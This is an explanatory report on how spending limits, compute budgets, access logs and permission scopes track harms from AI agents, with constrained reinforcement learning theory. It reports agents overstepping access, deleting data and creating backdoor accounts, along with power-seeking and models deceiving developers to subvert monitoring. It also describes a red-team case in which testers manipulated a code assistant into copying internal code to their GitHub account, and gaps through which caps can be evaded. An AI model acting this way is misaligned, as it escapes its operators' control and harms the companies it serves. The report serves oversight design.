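# Budget and resource caps as cost constraints on AI agents in cyber, financial and resource-acquiring tasks

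## What makes a harm only partly measurable?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task using tools, for example by running code, sending network requests or making payments. These actions leave records. A server logs each request, a bank logs each payment, and a data centre meters processor time. A budget or resource cap limits one of these recorded quantities, and a system outside the agent enforces it by blocking further use once the agent reaches the limit.

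Caps are attractive because they are simple. An operator who has no idea what an agent is planning can still refuse its 1,001st payment. But operators rarely care about the number of payments or requests itself. They worry that the agent will gain lasting access to a company's systems, a hold over a market or influence over people, none of which can be measured directly. The recorded quantity serves as a proxy for these harms. A cap on it protects people only to the extent that the proxy rises and falls with the harm, and how closely it does so varies a good deal between kinds of harm.

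### Reward and cost

Much of the thinking about such limits comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and a program scores the results. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase this score, called the reward. Anything the reward leaves out doesn't count, so a delivery robot rewarded only for speed isn't trained to go around a flower bed.

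A designer can build safety into the reward by subtracting points for damage. The designer must then decide, for example, how many seconds of saved time would justify trampling a flower bed, and the wrong penalty produces a robot that either tramples everything or does not move. The alternative is to record damage as a separate score, the cost, and to train for as much reward as possible while keeping the total cost below a limit. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe-training methods, favour this approach because the designer states the requirement and training finds the trade-off. In their experiments, a policy counts as safe if its average cost per run, over 128 test runs, stays below 25. Such a condition is called a cost constraint, and its formal version comes with mathematical guarantees about the cost as recorded.

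A recorded cost is the number that a meter or log assigns to an agent's actions, as distinct from the harm those actions do. In a simulator, the designer can make the two nearly match.

### From collisions to lost control

A measured cost can match a harm closely, as it does for collisions. In CRAX, the physics software computes the position of every body at every moment, so the program can add to the cost at the very step when a robot strikes a solid obstacle. The same method covers a robot that breaks a speed limit, puts a restricted limb on the ground or leaves its permitted area, and none of these cases requires interpretation. Some of the costs are still coarse. Hitting a solid obstacle adds the same cost whether the robot grazes it or crashes into it, although the cost for hazard zones can grow with how far the robot has intruded. Designers can usually make the coarse costs more precise,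 because the speed and depth of an impact are also physical quantities.

Loss of social or political control is at the other extreme, because observers disagree about whether it has happened at all. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even extensive discussions tend not to define control, and they note one view that humanity cannot lose control of AI because it never had it. They propose defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition is sensible, but it doesn't give a single measure of control, because one group can be in control while another has lost it, and the same group can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one.

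Better data would only partly help. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a future in which firms, states and audiences hand over so much work to AI systems that people no longer steer the economy, culture or government. This could happen without any system seizing power, while people grow richer and the economy looks healthy by traditional measures. The paper suggests new indicators, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems and the scale of AI spending that no human supervises. It also concedes that many of the systems involved have no outside reference point to check such measurements against. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that any such assessment involves normative judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Culture may be even harder to assess. *Memetic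 Capture* (2026) argues that culture forms the preferences by which people judge it, so a drift away from human influence might never feel like a loss to those living through it. This claim is hard to test, because an absence of complaint would fit both such a drift and a change that people welcome. A limit on one agent's spending would do little about this drift, which Kulveit and colleagues note can continue while every individual system does exactly what its operator asked.

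Many harms are only partly measurable because the events are clear but their significance is not. When an agent breaks into a company's network, the servers may record every login and every file it reads, to the millisecond, without showing which of those entries gave the agent a way back in. A trading firm's books show the price and quantity of each order, but whether a trade was bad depends on later prices and on what else the firm holds. A meter that shows a job used 500 processor-hours gives the same figure whether the job was the assigned one or a second copy of the agent that nobody approved. Caps are most tempting for harms like these because there is always something to count.

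### Three questions about a measure

How measurable a harm is depends on whether any instrument records the event, whether the record arrives in time for a person or a program to stop the action, and whether the recorded number tracks the size of the harm. A meter can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another, and an argument that a cap "works" often rests on only one of them.

Chin and colleagues reach a similar list by treating control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and examining how the sensing can fail. A sensor can fail totally, as when a truck driver has the sun in his eyes and sees almost nothing. An indicator can lag, as when a political party relies on a poll that was accurate before a scandal but is now useless. A working, timely sensor can still lack the resolution to separate what matters from what does not, as when a driver who has forgotten his glasses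 can make out other vehicles but not a child running into the road.

They also describe distorted sensing, where the gaps in the record follow a pattern. Their example is a bus company that plans its routes using data from its timetable app and so misses many elderly passengers. An activity log that covers only an agent's approved tools has the same defect, and it is worse in practice because the log misses the activity an operator would most want to see.

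### Ten thousand downloads and one password

Suppose a company lets an agent collect documentation from its network and logs every request. On Monday the agent downloads 10,000 files that the company already publishes on its website. On Tuesday it sends one request, and the reply contains an administrator's password.

On both days the log records all 10,001 requests, but the timing of the harm differs. The downloads take a while, and a cap of 5,000 requests a day would stop them halfway. The password is exposed as soon as the server answers. An alarm one second later still helps, because somebody can then change the password, but the agent may already have created another account for itself.

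Counting requests ranks the harm of the two days in the wrong order. Monday used 10,000 times as many requests as Tuesday, and the gap in data was even wider because a password takes up only a few dozen bytes. Yet Monday did almost no harm, while the company may have lost its whole network because of Tuesday. A tighter cap would not help, since the only cap that would stop Tuesday's single request is one that allows no requests at all.

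Weighting the log entries, so that reading a public file counts as 0 and a request to the password store counts as 10,000, improves the measure for the routes the designer has thought of. But passwords also turn up in old backup scripts, configuration files and emails, and reading one of those looks the same in the log as reading anything else. How much harm an entry represents also depends on facts it doesn't record, such as whether the password still works, what the account opens and whether the agent keeps a copy. If an administrator had asked the agent to renew that password, the log might contain the same line even though there was no harm.

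A milder form of the problem arises in robot training. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the usual cost total treats a few severe events as equal to many mild ones. They add a measure, the expected maximum number of consecutive steps that incur a cost, to distinguish prolonged violations from occasional ones. This is a good guide to severity when a robot stays inside a hazard zone. On the company's network, if every request carries a cost, it would wrongly rate Monday's long run of downloads as more severe than Tuesday's single request.

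### Harms that people count afterwards

Some harms, such as deaths and financial losses, can be measured reliably, but only after the fact. Legislators use these measures to define serious harm. California enacted SB 53, a law on the developers of the largest AI models, on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The threshold of 50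 people is a legislative choice, and a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives it as more than 100.

This total is workable as a threshold for legal duties. Investigators can count the dead and accountants can value the damage, and the law gives a developer 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident to report it (24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury). The same total would be close to useless as a cost charged at each step of an agent's work, because nobody knows the dollar figure when the agent sends a request. Nearly every step would add nothing to the total, including the step at which an agent installs a back door, a hidden way into a system that it can use later. The total would stay at zero until somebody used the back door, and by then it would be too late for a limit on damage to prevent the harm. Training against such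 a cost would not work well either, because a policy learns from repeated examples and each example would be a disaster.

The total harm from an incident is also hard to divide among the model's individual steps. The model, its operators and the victim's own defences all contribute to it, and there is no rule for how much of a billion-dollar loss to assign to the 312th request. One could assign to each step a forecast of the damage it will lead to, but the forecast would have its own errors and would lack the reliability that made deaths and dollars attractive as measures.

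The statute's list of critical safety incidents also favours harms that people can count. In the text that AGORA reproduces, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model each qualify under their own clauses only if they result in death or bodily injury. However, a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, can qualify even if nobody is hurt, provided that its conduct demonstrates a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. To cover a danger that has not yet injured anyone, the drafters had to rely on a judgement of its size instead of a count.

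### Strategic harm and power-seeking

With both the stolen password and the unused back door, the damage lies in what the agent can now do. Strategic harm is of this kind. It is a changed position, such as lasting access, control or dependence, and no single recorded event contains it.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, similarly contrasts the passive damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown with the harm from an agent that is working to keep its position. Contamination can spread, but it does not try to spread or resist the people who clean it up, whereas the agent would resist them. This difference also affects measurement, because inspectors can take their time surveying passive damage, while an agent may extend or hide its position as they measure it.

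His example is an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, cuts off one of two towns during certain storms. This may be very harmful, and somebody could put a figure on the lost output, but it is not a bid for power. It would become one if the system hacked into other computers to improve its calculations or resisted being taken off the grid. Those acts might cause far less measurable damage than the blackout.

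Power here means, informally, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, though researchers have also given it a formal measure. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep more power than the assigned task needs. Carlsmith's narrower definition covers only active efforts that the designers did not intend and that arise from problems with the system's objectives. Under the broader definition, an operator can judge a system by its conduct without first determining what caused it. Neither definition requires the system to crave power as a human might. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a system that manages a company's supply chain. The system can gather resources and keep its options open simply because these are effective ways to do that job.

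Capable agents are expected to seek resources because money, computing power and access are useful for nearly any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. An agent that plans well will therefore tend to include acquiring them in its plans, whatever its goal. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of the objects, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith notes that the environment was very simple and that it is unclear how much planning to ascribe to the agents. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong but the empirical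 evidence from the systems of that time weak.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the theoretical case is weaker than it looks, because showing that a resource would help an agent reach its goals does not show that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that language models show a good grasp of such scruples. When he told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give people tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sound moral reasons. An answer in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent will do with tools and a long task, but he is right that an agent may not pursue every resource that would help it.

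Thorstad disputes the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, but he accepts that lesser misalignments may arise and escape detection. A company can justify capping an agent's spending with a weaker claim, that agents sometimes take more money, computing power or access than the task requires, whether because of a badly specified goal or an ordinary mistake.

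## What do access logs, spending limits, compute budgets and permission scopes record?

A company that wants to limit an agent to what its task requires usually has four tools. Access logs list the agent's requests, spending limits track the money it spends, compute budgets track the processing it uses, and a permission scope defines the actions and data its credentials allow. Administrators used these tools long before AI agents existed, to trace faults, divide bills and keep staff out of one another's files. As proxies for the harm an agent might do, they differ in what unit they count, who does the counting and how soon anyone sees the result.

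### Access logs

An access log records individual events, usually one request each. The server that receives the request writes the entry, typically within a second, and includes the time, the account, the network address and the file or service concerned. This makes the log the most detailed of the four records and the best one for working out what an agent did. If an agent deletes a folder by mistake, an administrator can use the log to find out which folder to restore.

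Somebody still has to read the log entries. When AI agents intruded on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the defenders needed four and a half days to catch up with them, although the company was monitoring its systems. By then the agents had taken about 17,600 actions, according to Cohesity's *when ai agents go rogue*, a blog post by a vendor of data-recovery software. That is fewer than three actions a minute, an unremarkable pace for a busy program. Logs also expire. A summary titled *Mandiant's 2026 Threats Report* includes a warning from Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, that the standard practice of keeping logs for 90 days can leave blind spots because some attackers stay in a network for over a year.

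Single entries are often harmless, and the pattern across them may be more useful. The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) advises security teams to record the order in which an agent uses its tools. A database query followed immediately by a call to an outside service is worth checking, even if the agent makes both kinds of request every day. Companies must combine records from different systems to do this, and Mandiant found that many clients had no register of their AI applications. Some business units had set up AI tools without telling the IT department, so security staff couldn't monitor them.

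A log also identifies an account but not who is using it. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an attacker who ran a team of AI agents from inside a victim's cloud systems, so their requests came from legitimate addresses. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), one criminal group collected API keys, which programs use in place of passwords, and tested them with requests too small to set off the owners' alarms.

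### Spending limits

A spending limit tracks money spent. The seller calculates the total by multiplying metered use by a price, and the customer sees it when the seller publishes it. The term "budget" can refer to either a hard limit, which blocks further purchases once the total reaches a set amount, or an alert, which sends a message but lets purchases continue.

On the large cloud platforms, a "budget" has mostly meant an alert. Google warned customers in its 2025 documentation that setting a Cloud Billing budget does not automatically cap their use or spending. Microsoft stated in its Azure documentation at that time that crossing a budget threshold triggers notifications but leaves the customer's resources running. Amazon let customers attach an action to a budget, such as withdrawing permissions or stopping certain machines, but the action can't trigger until the billing data updates.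 Amazon updated its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and Microsoft said its cost data was usually available within 8 to 24 hours.

An agent can spend a lot in eight hours. In September 2026, Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reported a case study from the new edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). With no attacker involved, an accounting agent fell into a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to paid services in less than an hour. The loop ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions that were under way. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) traces the loop to a corrupted empty value, which the agent encountered while looking for anomalies in a financial-services provider's ledger. The tool that should have formatted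 the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct it.

These figures work out to more than four calls a second at a little over $3 each. If the pace was even, a hard limit of 200 calls would have ended the episode in under a minute, for less than $700. An alert that relied on billing data several hours old would have arrived long after the loop ended. Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, also wants the check to come before each paid action. But he points out that the agent could write directly to the billing databases, which is how a reasoning loop came to disturb live transactions. A spending limit would have reduced the number of attempts without making any of them safer, since a bad database entry costs almost nothing to write.

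Customers do not always know which kind of budget they have. *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time* (2026), which retells reports by the news site The Register, describes a Sydney developer, Isuru Fonseka, who believed he had a $250 spending cap. Someone misused his compromised API key, and he woke up to charges of roughly 17,000 Australian dollars. Another victim's bill reached $10,138 in about 30 minutes. The account is second-hand, but either an alert mistaken for a hard limit or a hard limit that acts on late data would allow charges like Fonseka's.

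Money is a good measure of harm when the harm is the bill itself. This is largely true of stolen access to AI models, where a thief runs up charges on somebody else's account. Help Net Security reports a case in which criminals made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs. In another case, an attacker used a key belonging to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, for about three weeks, and METR valued the lost credits at around $600,000, according to Biometric Update. Humans directed these thefts, but an agent's calls would have been charged in the same way. A hard spending limit on each key would have kept the losses close to the sum the owner chose.

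Most of the damage that agents do may never appear on a bill. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the data-security vendor Cyera, counts 137 incidents in which an agent damaged a real system, lost money or took unauthorised actions in a user's name. The study classes 10 of these as financial harm in its chart but 19 in its text, so the categories are evidently loose. Many more incidents involved deletion of data or code, 69 or 65 depending on the count. An agent can delete a database with a single command that adds little to the bill. Spending also counts against the limit of whoever owns the key, so an agent that got hold of another party's key could spend heavily without touching its own budget.

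### Compute budgets

A compute budget limits how much processing an agent can use, measured in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), model calls, steps or processor-hours. The model's provider counts tokens and normally reports them with each reply. The framework (the software that runs the agent's loop) counts steps, and a data centre's scheduler counts processor time. These counts arrive within seconds or minutes, so a compute budget can stop a loop that would finish before the billing system recorded its cost.

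The choice of unit matters because calls differ in how much work they involve. An agent in a long session rereads its growing history at every turn. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, estimates that the cost of a turn can climb from roughly $0.001 at the start to about $0.50 by turn 100, according to figures quoted by SC Media. Both count as one turn against a turn limit, although the later one costs about 500 times as much. OWASP adds that each request can stay within its own limit while many long sessions together run up hundreds of dollars, so an operator who caps every session also needs a cap on total spending.

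*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) measured how far a limit on steps can diverge from a limit on dollars. It ran the same retry loop through several agent frameworks with a cap of $0.0054. With the wordier models, frameworks that limited only steps or turns exceeded the cap by up to 1,395%. Two tools that tracked dollars did better, but they checked the total only after each call, so each let through one call that broke the limit. The amounts are tiny and don't indicate typical losses, but the result shows that an operator who wants to limit spending should not rely on a step count.

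Token counts track cost more closely, but they also have gaps. Some models reason at length before they answer, and Khan notes that their providers bill for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output length does not cover. A cost estimate that ignores this reasoning can be far too low. The customer also has to trust the provider's count, and a provider may omit the final figure if the customer cancels a reply partway through.

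All these units measure how much an agent uses but not why, so an unapproved copy of the agent can look like a legitimate job, and stealing a password barely adds to the total. They also count only use on the metered system, so an agent that moved its work to another machine would appear to be using less.

### Permission scopes

An administrator writes permission scopes as a set of grants, each of which pairs an action with a resource, such as reading the customer database or sending data to a particular website. The identity system, which checks credentials, then allows or refuses each request before it takes effect. Permission scopes have no running total, and counting the grants is of little use because one right to change the payroll matters more than a hundred rights to read public files.

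The check comes early enough to prevent harm, and it works best against mistakes. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete it, even by mistake. This covers the deletions that make up about half of Cyera's incidents, which a spending limit would hardly register. Churchill suggests that the agent in the accounting case should only have been able to propose a correction, which a person or a second check would then apply. The loop would still have cost money, but it could not have altered live data.

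A permission scope does not prevent harmful uses of the access it grants. Help Net Security describes an assessment in which Mandiant's testers demonstrated this on an internal AI assistant that managed a company's code. They persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it a credential for an outside account they controlled on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. GitHub was on the company's list of approved sites, and the assistant copied sensitive internal code to the testers' account. The assistant had legitimate reasons to read the code and to use GitHub, but combining the two caused the harm.

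An API key's permissions can also expand without its owner granting anything new. According to *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time*, the Australian developer's case was part of a wave in which customers had put Google Maps API keys on public web pages, as Google's instructions told them to. Google then expanded what the keys could do without clearly disclosing it, so the same keys could run its Gemini models at the customers' expense.

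Found credentials have a similar effect. After breaking into a company's cloud account, attackers commonly search its code and databases for more passwords and keys. Help Net Security describes some who created backdoor accounts to keep their access, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. An administrator reviewing the list of accounts would have seen an ordinary name with valid permissions. An agent that created such an account would gain lasting access, which is strategic harm, but the list would show only another account.

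### Sixty-three overruns

These instruments handle accidental overspending best, and Khan's study has the fullest record of it. It catalogues 63 confirmed incidents between 2023 and 2026 in which agents built on language models ran over budget. Khan selected 21 GitHub projects that carried labels such as "ai-agent", had at least 1,000 stars (a rough sign of popularity) and either offered a budget setting or had a public complaint about runaway costs. Khan then searched the projects' complaints for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", which gave 167 candidates, and kept 110. The 110 were the 63 incidents, 28 gaps that the software's maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

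Khan sorted all 110 entries, not just the incidents, into eight types of failure. The largest group, with 27 entries, is loops in which an agent retries a failing step. Another 22 entries involve costs that the software failed to show or count properly. Growth in the text that an agent sends to the model accounts for 13 entries, and growth in stored data for another 13. In 12, the framework had no working overall budget, and in 11, an agent handed work to several helpers without effective control over their combined spending. Six entries involve settings that the software silently dropped before they reached the provider, and another six involve images that inflated the cost. The boundaries between the types are not sharp, and a second person who sorted the entries independently agreed with Khan only moderately, at 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

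Most of the losses in the catalogue were small. The largest, reported by one user, was about $2,150 and accounts for most of the catalogue's total. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The $50,000 accounting loop cost more than 20 times as much as the largest loss in the catalogue, perhaps because a large firm gives its agents more expensive services and higher limits than an individual programmer would accept.

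The catalogue cannot be used to estimate how common overruns are, because Khan went looking for them. A check of 20 popular projects, chosen without regard to budget complaints, found similar reports in 12. This suggests the problem is widespread among projects, but it isn't a rate per user or per run. Khan also remarks that no overrun in the catalogue was prevented before a user had paid for it. The catalogue would probably omit most prevented overruns anyway, since people rarely file a complaint about a cost that a cap stopped.

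Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026), which surveyed large companies, reports that 97% had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity, and 36% had seen one exceed it by enough to materially affect budgets or operations. Only 32% had an automatic breaker for loops and retries. These figures are a rough guide to frequency. Cognizant sells consulting services in this area, and a session can exceed expectations by a small amount, so the 36% is more useful than the 97%.

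Khan argues that a working cap would bound the financial loss from all eight types. This is convincing because every type reaches the user as a charge. The recorded cost is therefore almost the same as the harm, and the operator can limit that harm without understanding the fault. The cap has to cover an agent's helpers jointly. In another of Khan's experiments, several helpers could each check the same balance before any had deducted its spending, and the total went over the cap in all 30 runs. With a counter that let only one helper use the balance at a time, spending stayed within the cap in all 30.

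### Five hundred calls or one

The same caps can also help when an outsider, rather than an accident, causes runaway use. Forcepoint, a security vendor, simulated an attack on a research assistant that follows up related topics. The assistant consulted a poisoned source that kept returning more topics. SC Media reports that, without a call budget or depth limit, the assistant made 500 calls at a nominal $0.02 each, or $10 in total. A protected version made one call and spent $0.02.

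The 500-to-1 ratio can't be attributed to the call budget alone, because the protected agent also had a limit on recursion (how far one task could lead to further tasks) and a circuit breaker that ended the run when the number of tasks grew too fast. Forcepoint had capped the demonstration at 500 calls, so the unprotected agent might have continued for much longer. The protected research assistant did very little research before it stopped after one call, and a company would want to know how often the same settings interrupt legitimate work. Forcepoint had not yet seen this attack outside its simulation.

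Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher who wrote up the simulation, thinks deciding who should notice is the harder problem. She argues that security teams rarely watch the cloud bill and finance teams rarely study how an agent works. An alert sent to the wrong department therefore does little good.

### Do agents know what they will spend?

External caps would matter less if an agent could foresee an overrun and stop by itself. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can foresee an overrun. They recorded five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, carrying out tasks with no budget. They then replayed each run to the same model turn by turn and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare that it could not finish within the budget. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, questions that required several searches, software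 repairs and the management of a simulated warehouse, where the budget covered dollars, weeks and storage space. Each model did 64 runs of the software repairs and 128 of each other task.

The models' estimates were too optimistic. In all 20 pairings of a model with a task, the models underestimated the resources they would still need more often than they overestimated them. The estimated range contained the true figure only 50.2% of the time in the best pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro on the warehouse task, and never in the worst. On runs that would fail, the models still mostly rated the task feasible after using 60% of the budget, and they tended to predict failure only in the last fifth.

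Models that performed better at a task were not much better at estimating the resources it would take. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly (75.8%), but its estimated ranges contained the true figure only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across the 20 pairings, the correlation between success and the quality of the estimates was only about 0.35. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a more capable model will estimate its own resource use better. After training, a smaller model, Qwen-7B, distinguished feasible tasks from infeasible ones with about 90% accuracy, up from 25.5%. Its ranges remained poor, containing the true figure at most 47% of the time even after further training.

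Flawed forecasts can still save tokens. Lin and colleagues applied a rule that ended a run once the model declared it impossible. The rule saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens on failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. For dollar spending in the warehouse, a straight-line projection from past spending was often about as accurate as the models' own estimates. An outside meter could make that projection without input from the agent.

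BAGEN measures forecasting, and an agent that foresees an overrun might still continue. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an older example of how a model responded to a token budget that appeared only in its instructions. The model used 258 tokens to reason through a question with no budget. It used 86 when told to use fewer than 50, and more, 157, when told to use fewer than 10. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a budget becomes a cap only when a system outside the agent counts the tokens and stops supplying them at the limit.

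The table sets the accidents that each proxy can catch beside the deliberate acts that it would miss.

| Proxy | Accidents it catches | Deliberate acts it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | Mistaken deletions, mass downloads and repeated failed requests, if somebody reads the log in time | One valuable read among routine ones; slow work under a legitimate account; activity in tools that the log does not cover |
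| Spending limit | Retry loops and runaway paid calls, if the limit blocks use and does not merely send an alert | Cheap acts such as copying a password or creating an account; spending through somebody else's key |
| Compute budget | Endless reasoning, ever-longer histories and tasks that multiply | Harm that needs little processing; work on machines outside the meter; work split between sessions with separate budgets |
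| Permission scope | Deletions, changes and payments that the task never required | Harmful combinations of allowed actions, such as sending internal code to an approved site; use of credentials that the agent finds |

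## What does a cost constraint on a budget guarantee?

The recorded cost in a cost constraint can be a token count, a bill or a tally of requests. Researchers usually study such constraints as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds a cost to each step and a limit, d, on the total cost.

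For a policy π, let R(π) be the expected total reward of a run and C(π) its expected total cost. The problem, which *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) sets out in this standard form, is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

An expected value is an average over all the ways a run could go, weighted by their probability. The constraint therefore limits the average cost of a run, and the cost of any particular run can exceed that limit.

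Eitan Altman set out the theory in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Joshua Achiam and colleagues adapted it to neural network policies in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). In 2019, OpenAI researchers released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for testing such methods. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that agents trained in Safety Gym without a constraint earned high rewards but broke the cost limits, and that agents trained with the Lagrangian method kept to the limits more consistently than those trained with Constrained Policy Optimization.

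### How a limit becomes a price

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price on cost. It combines reward and cost into a single quantity,

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ is the price and can't be negative. Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible when λ takes whatever value makes L smallest. If a policy's average cost is above d, a higher λ can push L down without limit, so that policy cannot be the answer. If its average cost is below d, the smallest L comes from λ = 0, and only the reward matters.

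In practice, the training program repeats four steps:

1. It lets the agent carry out a batch of runs and records the reward and cost of each.
2. It compares the average cost of the batch with d.
3. It adds η × (average cost − d) to λ, where η is a small step size, and sets λ to zero if the result is negative. The price rises when the agent breaks the limit and falls when the agent has room to spare.
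4. It adjusts the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the cost.

*Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (Rajput and Vogelstein, 2026) applies this method to a small coding model that can ask the user questions before it writes a program. The cost is the number of questions, and η is 0.1. If the limit is 0.75 questions per task and a batch averages 0.85, λ rises by 0.01, which slightly increases the penalty for each question in the next round of training.

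When training settles, λ approximates the shadow price, which is the extra reward the agent could earn if its limit were one unit higher. It therefore also approximates what the agent would gain by getting around the limit. Rajput and Vogelstein found that λ stayed close to zero for limits above one question per task, meaning that extra questions would have added little to the model's reward.

According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the method is guaranteed to reach the best policy with unlimited data, because the best result under the right penalty on spending equals the best result under the limit. With limited data, the penalty and the policy can oscillate. A high penalty makes the agent spend less, the penalty then falls, and the agent starts to spend more again. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement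 Learning* (2026) describes such oscillations as intrinsic to traditional versions of the method. Rajput and Vogelstein, who trained for only 80 rounds of 32 runs, suspect that their small batches made the penalty unstable.

### What an average hides

Suppose an operator sets d = $100 for an agent that buys data. The agent spends nothing in 99 runs and $10,000 in the hundredth. The average is $10,000 ÷ 100 = $100 per run, so the policy satisfies the constraint.

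A limit on average cost still restricts how often very expensive runs can happen. If costs can't be negative, then by Markov's inequality at most one run in k can cost k times the limit or more. With a $100 limit, at most 1% of runs can cost $10,000 or more, and at most 0.1% can cost $100,000 or more. A firm that launches 10,000 runs a day can expect to spend at most about $1 million a day, which is a useful guarantee if it only cares about the total. The guarantee is much less useful if a single $10,000 run can do damage that thousands of cheap runs don't make up for.

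The example is extreme, but average constraints do favour policies of this kind. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such constraints typically require policies that choose some actions at random. The best policy may take an expensive action in just enough runs to bring the average up to the limit.

One alternative is to limit how often a run goes over budget. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, using language-model agents that carry out requests in a simulated world of apps. Each agent had a budget of tokens, steps or calls to the apps, and saw at every turn how much remained. The researchers also gave each budget size its own constraint and penalty. Under a single shared constraint, an agent could exceed the tight budgets and still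 comply by staying within the generous ones.

A limit on how often an agent overspends doesn't limit how much it overspends, so one of their methods adds a penalty that grows with the overspend. The table shows three kinds of limit applied to the agent that buys data.

| Spending over 100 runs | Average of at most $100 | Over $100 in at most 5% of runs | Never over $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 in 99 runs, $10,000 in one | Met ($100) | Met (1%) | Broken |
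| $0 in 98 runs, $10,000 in two | Broken ($200) | Met (2%) | Broken |
| $0 in 90 runs, $150 in ten | Met ($15) | Broken (10%) | Broken |
| $100 in every run | Met ($100) | Met (0%) | Met |

Operators also have to estimate averages and frequencies from a sample of runs, which can easily miss rare events. If one run in 1,000 is disastrous, a test of 128 runs, the number used in CRAX, has about an 88% chance of containing no disastrous runs.

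### Never over the limit

McMahan and Zhu study the strictest of these limits, which they call an anytime constraint. If the budget is B and the costs of successive steps are c₁, c₂ and so on, the constraint requires that

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ ≤ B at every step k, with probability 1.

A constraint on average spending doesn't guarantee that an agent stays within its budget at all times. A car, for example, stops when its tank is empty, even if its average fuel use is within the limit. The best policy under an average constraint can provably violate an anytime constraint, which forbids overspending at any point, by an arbitrarily large amount. Setting a smaller average budget as a safety margin doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting policy can earn far less reward than the best policy that never overspends.

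An agent has to track its spending if it is to respect an anytime constraint without being needlessly cautious. With a $100 budget, the agent can make a $30 purchase after spending $60, but not after spending $80. McMahan and Zhu therefore make the running total part of the state and, at each step, remove every action that could take the total over the budget. This leaves an unconstrained Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve.

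The drawback is the amount of computation. If every cost is a whole number of dollars, a budget of $100 allows 101 possible totals, and the planner may have to consider each of them in every state. If costs are in cents, there are 10,001. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The problem is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness, because it then includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. With two budgets, it is NP-hard in general to find any policy that respects both, although an agent that can always stop at no cost can comply by stopping.

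In tests, the exact method took about a minute to plan 15 steps, while an approximate method that tolerates a 10% overspend planned 100 steps in about two seconds. An operator who can't spend more than $100 can give the approximate method a budget of $90.90, though this sacrifices some reward.

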